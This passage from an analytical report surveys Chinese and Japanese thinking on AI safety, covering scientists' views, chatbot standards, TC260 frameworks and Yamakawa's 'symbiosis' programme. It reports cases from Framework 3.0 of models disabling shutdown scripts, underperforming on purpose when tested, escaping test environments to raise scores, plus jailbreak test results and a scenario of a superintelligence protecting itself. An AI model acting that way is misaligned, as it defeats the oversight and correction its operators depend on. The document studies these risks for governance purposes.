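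Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance together, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He complains that in practice capability is far ahead. The idea is clear enough as a slogan for a laboratory's budget, but nobody has a common scale for measuring safety and capability, so the angle of the line depends on how someone draws the axes.

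The same proposal includes a "causal ladder" of three kinds of safety technique. Techniques on the lowest rung train a model to be roughly aligned, those on the middle rung let people intervene in what it does, and those on the top rung have it reflect on its own conduct and its understanding of human values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions how Zhou and his colleagues sort techniques among the rungs. It also finds that the laboratory's SafeWork-R1, a model meant to be safe by design, is trained much like other leading models. It still credits Zhou with supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China.

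Huang agrees with Zhou that safety gets too little money, but he has supported different remedies over time. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. In 2025 he said that people should speed up work on defences without slowing capability. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the state-backed laboratory that he chairs, has produced little safety research of its own.

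Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China and a professor at Tsinghua, doubts that complete control of AI is a coherent goal. In his view a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent, so "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'". In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines became as clever as humans, but had already lost it with rudimentary ones. He meant neural networks whose behaviour nobody can explain or reliably predict. His examples of the danger are biased algorithms and fraud with faked video, and he recommends thorough testing and legal limits on misuse. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

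Xue Lan, a governance scholar who also works at Tsinghua, treats AI safety as a problem of institutions. He led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that calls AI safety a global public good, a term economists use for something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, such as the eradication of a disease. Countries tend to underinvest in such goods unless they agree to share the effort. On this view, China and the United States benefit from each other's safety research and are harmed by each other's accidents. Xue also co-wrote with Yao a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems.

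### Wang Huanchao's case against value alignment

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the research institute of the internet company Tencent, previously defended value alignment, the concept these scientists are trying to put into practice. In a 2026 essay, Wang rejects it as a "pseudo-concept" and gives three reasons.

First, Wang argues that values cannot serve as a target, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and have no common measure. Training on human feedback needs a common measure because it turns people's judgements into scores. Second, "humanity" has never appointed anyone to speak for it. Wang calls it "value ghostwriting" when an American company writes principles for its chatbot, because a few employees are drafting values in everyone else's name. Third, people and AI influence each other. People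 who write with AI every day start to absorb its standards for good writing and proper answers, so the values that the system is supposed to learn are partly its own product.

Wang therefore calls much of today's alignment work "theatre" and compares it to airport checks that calm passengers without stopping attackers. Wang would replace alignment with deliberation, in which the people affected keep discussing what AI should do and no answer is final. Companies would have to say who wrote any document presented as representing human values, explain how they settle conflicts, and publish what they spend on alignment. Sociologists, teachers and psychologists would study how AI changes people. People would drop words like "superintelligence" from public debate and concentrate on problems they can already observe.

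The essay's numbers are much weaker than its argument. Wang writes that a Berkeley team found 67 conflicting principles in Anthropic's published "constitution", that alignment training reduced models' performance on some tasks by 8.3 to 14.7 per cent, and that alignment job openings at leading laboratories fell by 40 per cent. Wang names some institutions but no identifiable papers, so these figures should count as unsupported.

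The argument about representation does not depend on them. English-speaking critics make similar complaints, and the "bidirectional" alignment that Jha and colleagues mention is close to Wang's third point. But deliberation cannot replace alignment altogether. If a citizens' assembly agreed on how a medical chatbot should talk to dying patients, somebody would still have to train the chatbot to do it and check that it did, which is alignment in the engineering sense. A model that deceives its operators would also defeat an assembly's decision, whatever values the assembly chose. Wang's case is therefore strong against companies that claim to speak for humanity, but it barely addresses the problem that worries Yao.

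Wang's ghostwriters are also all American. Chinese chatbots have authors too, including officials who decide what may be said about politics, but the essay does not ask who appointed them. The essay's English translator agrees that humanity is not a single subject but finds the charge of theatre too harsh on researchers doing real work. The translator also suggests that alignment may be a heavier burden in China, where computing power is scarcer.

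### What developers do

In October 2026, Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, took steps to limit the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it. During development, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

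Intervening during training makes sense for an open model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can watch for hackers and cut them off, but it can't do that once people have their own copies. A skill the model never learned is also harder to recover than one hidden behind a refusal. But the effect was modest, and the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. The intervention is also more a protection against misuse than a way to align the model with a user's intentions, because a model that followed those intentions perfectly would be very useful to a criminal.

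Moonshot's openness about the result is rare. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Companies may have tested more models privately. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in 2025, assesses frontier risks internally without publishing its findings.

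Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu signed an international set at the Seoul summit in 2024, and 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and that the developers of GLM-5.3 had released the model in stages. It also described how DeepSeek tries to stop agents from gaming their rewards, which is an alignment problem in the narrowest sense.

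Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), who visited the laboratories, give a less encouraging picture in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They describe developers who generally treat safety as regulatory compliance and rarely make loss of control a priority. Several people told them that American limits on chip sales make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut back on testing. The explanation is plausible, but it also serves the interests of companies that want to buy more chips.

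### What Chinese readers learn from Western essays

Readers in China can follow the foreign debate through Chinese media without waiting for translated books. Calvin Duff, who held a fellowship at Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected 61 mainland Chinese media sources about four Western essays on very advanced AI. The results appeared in AI Frontiers as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

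The essays were Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which calls for an American project to keep the lead; "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, about mutual deterrence; "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, about a race between the United States and China; and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 Chinese articles, and Duff estimates that the coverage of each probably reached over a million readers. "Situational Awareness" drew 13 articles and "Superintelligence Strategy" drew six.

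Of the 61 sources, 85 per cent took no position on the essay they described. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The share was 60 per cent among sources on "AI 2027" and 18 per cent among those on Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. One financial news site published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

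Duff thinks most of these cuts were the editors' own choice, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources discuss the rivalry openly. Fear of trouble probably influenced the editors, as did the fact that readers are more interested in technology than in geopolitics. Chinese audiences therefore receive the argument that AI could escape human control, but much of the argument about China is missing.

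Duff describes the coverage as sympathetic, but a neutral summary shows that an editor thought the essay worth reading, not that anyone agreed with it. The sample includes only articles that covered the essays, so it cannot show how many outlets ignored them. The articles do establish that the worry about losing control circulates in ordinary Chinese technology news, not only among scientists who attend international meetings.

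### CnAISDA

Those scientists wanted an institution of their own after Britain and the United States announced safety institutes in November 2023. At a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese counterpart. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival bodies, and people put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September, Zeng named a national network on a slide he showed at the United Nations. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris.

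Singer and colleagues reconstructed this history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They describe CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. It uses Tsinghua's telephone number and address. Because it was a coalition, the government did not have to choose among rival institutions, and Yao, Xue and others gained a recognised platform. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a centre at Tsinghua, presented the association abroad as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes.

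Its main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign counterparts, and it also advises the government. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter reported. In its founding document, it asks scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" for AI. The English text also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text mentions only giving early warning. Somebody could later check whether a threshold was kept to, so the English version is a slightly stronger commitment.

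When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. By comparison, the British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Fu said it had official support, but its relationship with the government was otherwise unclear. Singer and colleagues suspect that China's leadership backed it largely to secure a place in international discussions, while its founders are sincerely afraid of catastrophe. Even if it was created for diplomacy, it may give worried scientists better access to officials.

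### A small and derivative field?

Sceptics doubt that the papers carry much weight. Lee finds that the Chinese researchers who worry about frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Experts also disagree. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

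Funding is another weakness. EconoTimes summarises Nick Corvino's argument that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires a foreign charity to register an office or work through a Chinese partner.

The charge of imitation also has some basis. The 2021 paper's list of risks, Concordia's categories and many of the research topics follow Western precedents. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes it as plausible that some experts talk about safety partly to present themselves as part of a global class of far-sighted scientists.

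The same essay rejects the stronger claim that the concern is a show for foreigners. Most of the speeches it examines were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. Borrowing is also normal in technical subjects. A method for detecting deception is equally useful in any country, and its foreign origin doesn't make Chinese work on it fake. Chinese writers also challenge the ideas they import, as in Zhang's doubts about obedience and Wang's attack on ghostwriting.

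The funding rules help show how deep Chinese interest in alignment goes. Most key groups belong to Chinese universities, and a state-backed laboratory is a major contributor, so their work is good evidence of domestic demand. These affiliations also limit what researchers can do. A professor at a Chinese university can publish a test showing that a model deceives its users, but would find it much harder to lead a public campaign against the company that made it.

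## What the Chinese state means by AI safety

The officials who oversee China's universities and laboratories use 安全, which means both safety and security, for much more than deceptive or uncontrollable models. One chapter of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest official survey of AI risks, covers models that invent facts or deceive their testers, leaks of personal data, and export controls that could cut China off from foreign chips.

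The Communist Party holds itself responsible for both maintaining public order and preventing accidents, so it sees a chatbot that encourages unrest and an agent that ignores its operators as failures of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a fear among Party leaders that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control.

### Development and safety

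Officials rarely mention safety without development. Their usual formula is 发展和安全并重, "equal weight on development and safety", and the AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law also pairs the two, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang explained the idea at Davos in January 2025 by comparing AI to driving on a highway, where a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control.

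The comparison works well for ordinary faults, because customers will avoid a chatbot that leaks their medical records. It is less helpful when safety work delays a model, because a laboratory that spends three extra months testing for deception may fall behind its competitors.

TC260, the state standards committee, repeats the "equal weight" formula in Framework 3.0, but in the same sentence it calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that the state was giving development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

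### The test for chatbots

The most practical definition of 安全 is in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It is the final version of the drafts that CSET translated, and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

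The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports a mandatory process in which companies register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and political language, describes meeting the CAC's standards as a condition of launching a model legally.

The requirements begin with the training data. Before collecting text from a website or dataset, a company must check a random sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it must check the data again and then filter everything that remains. Assessors later examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be free of such content.

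The company must then test the model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it updates every month. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks on the standard's list.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism; promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
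| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright; disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health; defamation; invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The Party's official list of socialist core values has twelve items, including democracy, freedom, harmony and patriotism. The standard converts these into eight kinds of forbidden content rather than requiring anyone to test whether a chatbot promotes them. The company writes questions designed to draw that content out, so the results depend heavily on how people interpret a phrase such as "undermining national unity".

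Colville found one set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard. An organisation involved in drafting the standard had helped write them. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and the democratisation of Taiwan as undermining national unity. They are not part of the standard, but they probably show how a cautious company would read it.

The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics and has to learn an acceptable way of talking about these subjects.

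This is value alignment in the engineering sense. An authority sets a moral standard, people label examples according to it, the company adjusts the model, and testers check the answers. American companies follow similar steps but write the principles themselves. The 90 per cent rule applies to the model's output before any separate filter removes the offending words, so the company has a strong reason to change the model itself.

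A small test by Colville suggests that some of this training persists wherever a model runs. He asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's model, which he used through an outside provider, named none and praised the government's protection of all ethnic groups. Zhipu's did much the same. Alibaba's recommended some programmes as well as government initiatives. One question to three models is too little to show how common such answers are, but it does show that models subject to the same rules can answer differently.

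The standard is mostly about what Jha and colleagues call social judiciousness, since the moral standard comes from outside the company. The state also settles by decree the question of authorship that Wang Huanchao raises about American companies. It decides whose values count, and a user who disagrees has no say.

The larger limitation is that the standard tests a model's answers and measures little about its aims. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its operators or resists being switched off, and none mentions help with building weapons, so a model could pass every question and still do all of these things.

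TC260 uses the phrase "value alignment" (价值观对齐) in a similarly narrow sense in Framework 3.0. It appears in the section on data, where TC260 warns that false or biased training material can disrupt a model's value alignment and lead to inaccurate or even illegal output.

Much of the standard has nothing to do with ideology. Companies need people's consent before training on their personal information. They must also let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and if the opt-out is a menu option, it must take no more than four clicks. Companies must let parents limit their children's use. CSET's translators doubt that the state can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

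### Three versions of a framework

Official thinking about loss of control appears mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. No version is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

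TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to carry out a diplomatic initiative that China had announced the year before. The framework already recognised the two dangers that dominate Western discussions of catastrophe, which James Zhang and colleagues identify in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) as loss of control and the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction. Version 1.0 did not discuss open-weight models in depth.

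Version 2.0, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle of the framework. A new appendix called for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, he thought the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

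TC260 now warned that terrorists might use AI to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles, and it advised developers to leave such sensitive material out of the training data. Moonshot later did something similar with material on hacking.

The treatment of open models was weaker. TC260 recognised that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain such a model for their own purposes. But it called only for more thorough assessment of these flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. They still considered the passage important because it was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject.

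Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme that grades risks by how capable a system is, what people use it for and how many people use it. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer take this as a sign that the framework is meant mainly for Chinese officials and companies, despite its official English translation. TC260 had also released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings that followed.

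Version 3.0, which TC260 released in Jinan on 14 September 2026, is much more specific about loss of control. TC260 lists unexpected behaviour, along with invented facts, among a model's inherent defects. It warns that a model may take system permissions without authorisation, hide its abilities or refuse instructions in order to complete a task.

A separate box describes reported cases in which some models disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down, others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 does not name the models or companies. In the preface, it also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may fail to predict or control the speed and direction of its development.

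Version 3.0's additions on weapons concern cyberattacks. TC260 writes that attackers can now give an AI system orders in everyday language and might build cyber weapons that act on their own. It also describes agents that decide to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task. More generally, it calls for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risks.

TC260 criticises both open and closed models. People can remove the safeguards from an open model, and nobody can repair every copy. The maker of a closed model sets the rules alone, and outsiders have trouble checking them. Criticising both suits a government that supports open models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai two months earlier, Xi Jinping had urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports.

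### What gets tested and planned for

The frameworks list dozens of risks but give little idea of which ones officials would deal with first. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, did rank risks, and in November 2025 it made loss of control a medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI, CAICT scored each risk by how much harm it could do, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. Loss of control scored very high on harm but low on likelihood and maturity. Data leaks from chatbots scored low on harm but high on the other two, and were ranked a medium priority.

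Immature technology is a questionable reason to wait when the harm could be permanent, because protections have to be ready before the danger arrives. A ministry with a limited budget might still reasonably start with problems it can already see. CAICT partly accepts the need to prepare early, since it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its estimate of likelihood may also have quickly become outdated, because less than a year later TC260 was describing models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

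CAICT's tests have followed its priorities. For the same report, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. When testers used advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. These results show a serious risk of misuse, but they do not show whether a model would deceive its operators.

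CAICT had planned to examine that too. Its original 2024 benchmark included categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. However, the results it published in 2025 covered only invented facts and coding models. A new version in February 2026 added deception, loss of control and self-awareness. AI Safety in China reported that the first results after that were about agents on phones and other personal devices. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories.

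Officials also admit to gaps in more ordinary testing. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster 央视新闻 in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and tests of the strength of models' safeguards.

TC260 published guidelines in September 2025 for responding to incidents involving generative AI, but *AI Safety in China* notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly. Two months later, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the release of models. Zeng Yi was one of the committee's leaders. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety.

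China's top leaders have paid more attention to AI risk since then. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In his Shanghai speech on 17 July, Xi said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, which wants governments to cooperate on AI, quotes this passage in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements, so it leaves out the rest of the speech. Risk was one of Xi's four themes, along with innovation, exchange between civilisations and global governance. He also complained about countries "overstretching" national security, amid a dispute over American restrictions on technology, according to AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts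 to guide AI* (2026).

Xi's speech still influenced the standards committee's main document, Framework 3.0, within two months. He had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and the framework's principle on loss of control repeats this list almost word for word. Neither text specifies what would trigger an emergency response or who would order it.

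### The same concern, or only the same word?

Colville disagrees with some Western observers who conclude that China and the West now worry about the same things, and cites three of them. Sheehan argues that the ambiguous Chinese term has begun to include international concerns about existential risk. Singer cites the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed as evidence of a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and Western developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes furthest, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

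Colville replies that they have mistaken use of the same word for agreement on its meaning. Ten of the 17 companies helped to write the chatbot standard, so he believes they understand "safety" in their commitments largely as the standard defines it, with political security first. He adds that some Western researchers count an authoritarian government's power to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk of AI in its own right. On that view, a chatbot that a Chinese official considers safe could be an example of the risk.

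The chatbot standard supports much of Colville's case, since it lists political content first and omits loss of control. But his inference about the companies is weaker, because a company can promise to prevent catastrophic accidents and also help to write censorship rules. Colville was also writing in the summer of 2025, before versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 3.0, TC260 describes behaviour that Western alignment researchers also worry about, such as sandbagging a test or disabling a shutdown script, and a censor would have little reason to list it.

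Clark's sentence is still too strong. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. The Chinese state seems to have added loss of control to its existing concerns without dropping any. It has set a pass mark for the older concerns, but for loss of control it has only a principle and a box of examples. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes leaders who have raised the subject but "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

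New rules, unlike more speeches, could settle what the Chinese state means by AI safety. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who called at its first meeting for anticipating frontier risks. Its published priorities for the year include agents and safeguards, but nothing specifically on loss of control. Colville's argument would be much weaker if the next chatbot standard required companies to test their models for deception and meet a minimum score. It would also be much weaker if China passed a law like the one proposed by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. The government has treated a general AI law as a low priority for now.

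The best evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously for its own sake would come from a case in which the two kinds of safety conflict. For example, the CAC might delay a model that follows the official line on Taiwan but hides its abilities from testers, even though the delay would hurt the national champion that submitted it.

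## Japan: coexistence with AI, and a small alignment community

Japanese researchers were discussing how people might live with very capable machines several years before most of them heard the word アライメント ("alignment"). A few of them have since argued that people will probably fail to control superintelligent AI and should prepare to coexist with it, a proposal with no close counterpart among Chinese officials or Californian laboratories. The alignment community around them is small and short of money, and the Japanese government has mostly focused on other risks.

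### Before the alignment debate

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher who then ran a laboratory at the internet company Dwango, helped to start the non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016) dates the founding to August 2015. Its members want to build AGI by "learning from the architecture of the entire brain" (*The whole brain architecture approach*, 2021). Machine-learning modules would do the work of different brain regions, and engineers would connect them using the brain's wiring as a guide.

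Yamakawa expected this design to make AI safer as well as quicker to build. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he said that a machine built like a brain would more easily come to share human behaviour and values, so people could still communicate with it after it had surpassed them. This approach to value alignment relies more on the machine's structure than on its training. The obvious difficulty is that people deceive and kill one another even though they all have human brains.

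He took the danger seriously and thought it was "not at all too early" to work on safety. He compared early humanity to people in a large field armed with bamboo spears, who could hardly wipe each other out, and modern humanity to people in a small room full of bombs. He also speculated that people might one day care more about the survival of intelligence in general than about that of the human race, an idea he returned to in later work.

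The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main association of AI researchers, set up an ethics committee in 2014, after critics objected to a cover of its journal that showed a robot woman holding a broom. The committee's work led to JSAI's *Ethical Guidelines* (2017). Eight of the nine articles concern the conduct of researchers, and Article 5 makes them responsible for "keeping AI under control". Article 9 concerns AI itself and requires an AI system to follow the same rules as JSAI's human members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

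The committee's chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, hoped Article 9 would make people discuss what being a member of society means, and compared it to Asimov's laws of robotics (Matsuo, 2017). He did not intend it as a plan for admitting robots to society. The committee had no immediate plans to check anyone's research against the guidelines. At a public meeting that May, according to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Matsuo said the technology in question did not exist yet.

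Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who spoke at the same meeting, distinguished ethics for researchers, ethics for the use of AI, and "ethical AI", meaning machines that behave morally. She put Article 9 in the last group, but noted that American-led documents of the time, including the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles, also dealt with ethical AI. The article is still unusual in treating AI as a possible colleague. It sets a goal for the machine's behaviour but gives no method for reaching it. It also fits poorly with Article 5, since most societies do not control their members the way engineers control equipment.

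### Two communities meet in Tokyo

Japanese researchers and Western alignment researchers met at the first Japan AI Alignment Conference on 11 and 12 March 2023. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, hosted it with Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker from the effective altruism movement, helped pay for it. Conjecture counted 65 participants, of whom 21 came from the West, 27 from Japan, and 17 attended online.

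Araya invited the Japanese participants, who came from universities, companies, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and RIKEN, Japan's largest public research institute. RIKEN had its own event that weekend, which kept some interested people away. The guests were therefore a small and partly accidental selection of Japanese AI researchers. The programme published by Conjecture and Araya included talks by Western speakers on the arguments for expecting misalignment and on AI governance. Ryota Kanai, Araya's chief executive, spoke about consciousness and intelligence, and Yamakawa spoke about a "life revolution" and digital minds.

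In a survey after the conference, 91 per cent of respondents said they would recommend the event to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they now knew more about alignment, and most respondents said the conference had left them feeling urgency and concern. Western participants tended to find it less useful, and one found it of no use at all.

Conjecture's staff also described "ontology barriers", meaning that the two groups started from different assumptions about what machines are. Their simple explanation was that the Japanese are optimistic about technology and expect AI to live in harmony with people. The more elaborate one was that Buddhist and Shinto ideas lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that a superintelligence will be conscious and "aligned by default". They quoted a senior RIKEN researcher: "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside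 one seems possible."

That remark does not fit the explanation very well. The RIKEN researcher began by ruling out control, but a person who expects AI to be aligned by default has no reason to bring it up. Many pessimists in California would agree with the first half of the remark and reject the second.

This account comes from Conjecture, the Western co-organiser, which had gone to Tokyo mainly to explain alignment. Before the event, Conjecture and Araya's *Japan AI Alignment Conference* had also promised Western researchers "a different set of AI safety thoughts from Japan". Afterwards, Conjecture discussed those thoughts mostly as an obstacle to communication. A report by the RIKEN researcher might well have described the barrier as a Western habit of assuming that whatever people cannot control will destroy them.

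The survey is also evidence against the religious explanation. If deep assumptions prevented Japanese researchers from seeing the problem, two days of talks should not have alarmed so many of them. However, people who choose to spend a weekend at an alignment conference are probably easier to alarm than their colleagues.

The practical results were modest. Participants set up an online discussion group that soon had nearly 150 members, and some began translating texts. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full time. Conjecture could not tell whether it had started a lasting research community or only a few conversations.

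### The case for symbiosis

Yamakawa, who by then worked at the University of Tokyo, turned the idea of living alongside a superintelligence into a research programme. He set it out in June 2024 and gave it a fuller justification in a Tokyo lecture in July 2025. The lecture is summarised in Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. His argument has five steps:

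1. Superintelligence will probably arrive, because stopping its development is very difficult and AI systems are starting to develop better AI.
2. People will probably not be able to control it as they wish.
3. It will try to preserve itself and its hardware, and may push people aside to do so.
4. People already have nuclear weapons and other technologies that could destroy them without any help from AI.
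5. Humanity's best chance of lasting survival is therefore a relationship that benefits both sides, in which friendly AI systems might even take charge of the most dangerous technologies.

The first three steps are close to Bostrom's reasoning. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), Yamakawa cites Bostrom for them and expects a superintelligence to put its own survival first and people second, so the leading Japanese advocate of coexistence does not believe that AI will be aligned by default. His fourth step differs from most English-language arguments because it compares life with an uncontrolled superintelligence to life with nuclear weapons and quarrelling governments, which is also unsafe.

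His 2024 proposal has three areas of research. The first is what a superintelligence might want and whether it would have any use for people. For example, the Go program AlphaGo learned from records of human games in its early training, and Yamakawa wants researchers to estimate when AI systems would stop needing such help. The second is how people might influence a superintelligence. The third is how people can adapt, through education, decentralised institutions and perhaps settlements in space.

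Some of his suggestions are less friendly than "symbiosis" implies, such as a switch for a worldwide electromagnetic pulse attack and deceiving the superintelligence about how many kill switches people have. He warns that such measures could destroy trust between people and the superintelligence. He also presents the whole programme as insurance, because nobody would need his research if superintelligence took more than a century to arrive, governments stopped it, or somebody found a way to control it.

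On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa launched *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) at a technology trade show near Tokyo. Its signatories declare, in a single sentence, that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is to let people and AIs "live in symbiosis and flourish together". The announcement contrasts this with Western "guardrails" and "alignment", and links it to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions.

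The first signatories included a science-fiction novelist, a manga artist, the mathematician Shun'ichi Amari, and Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who has long argued that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (Yamakawa, 2025) reports more than 170 signatures a month later, which is few for an open petition.

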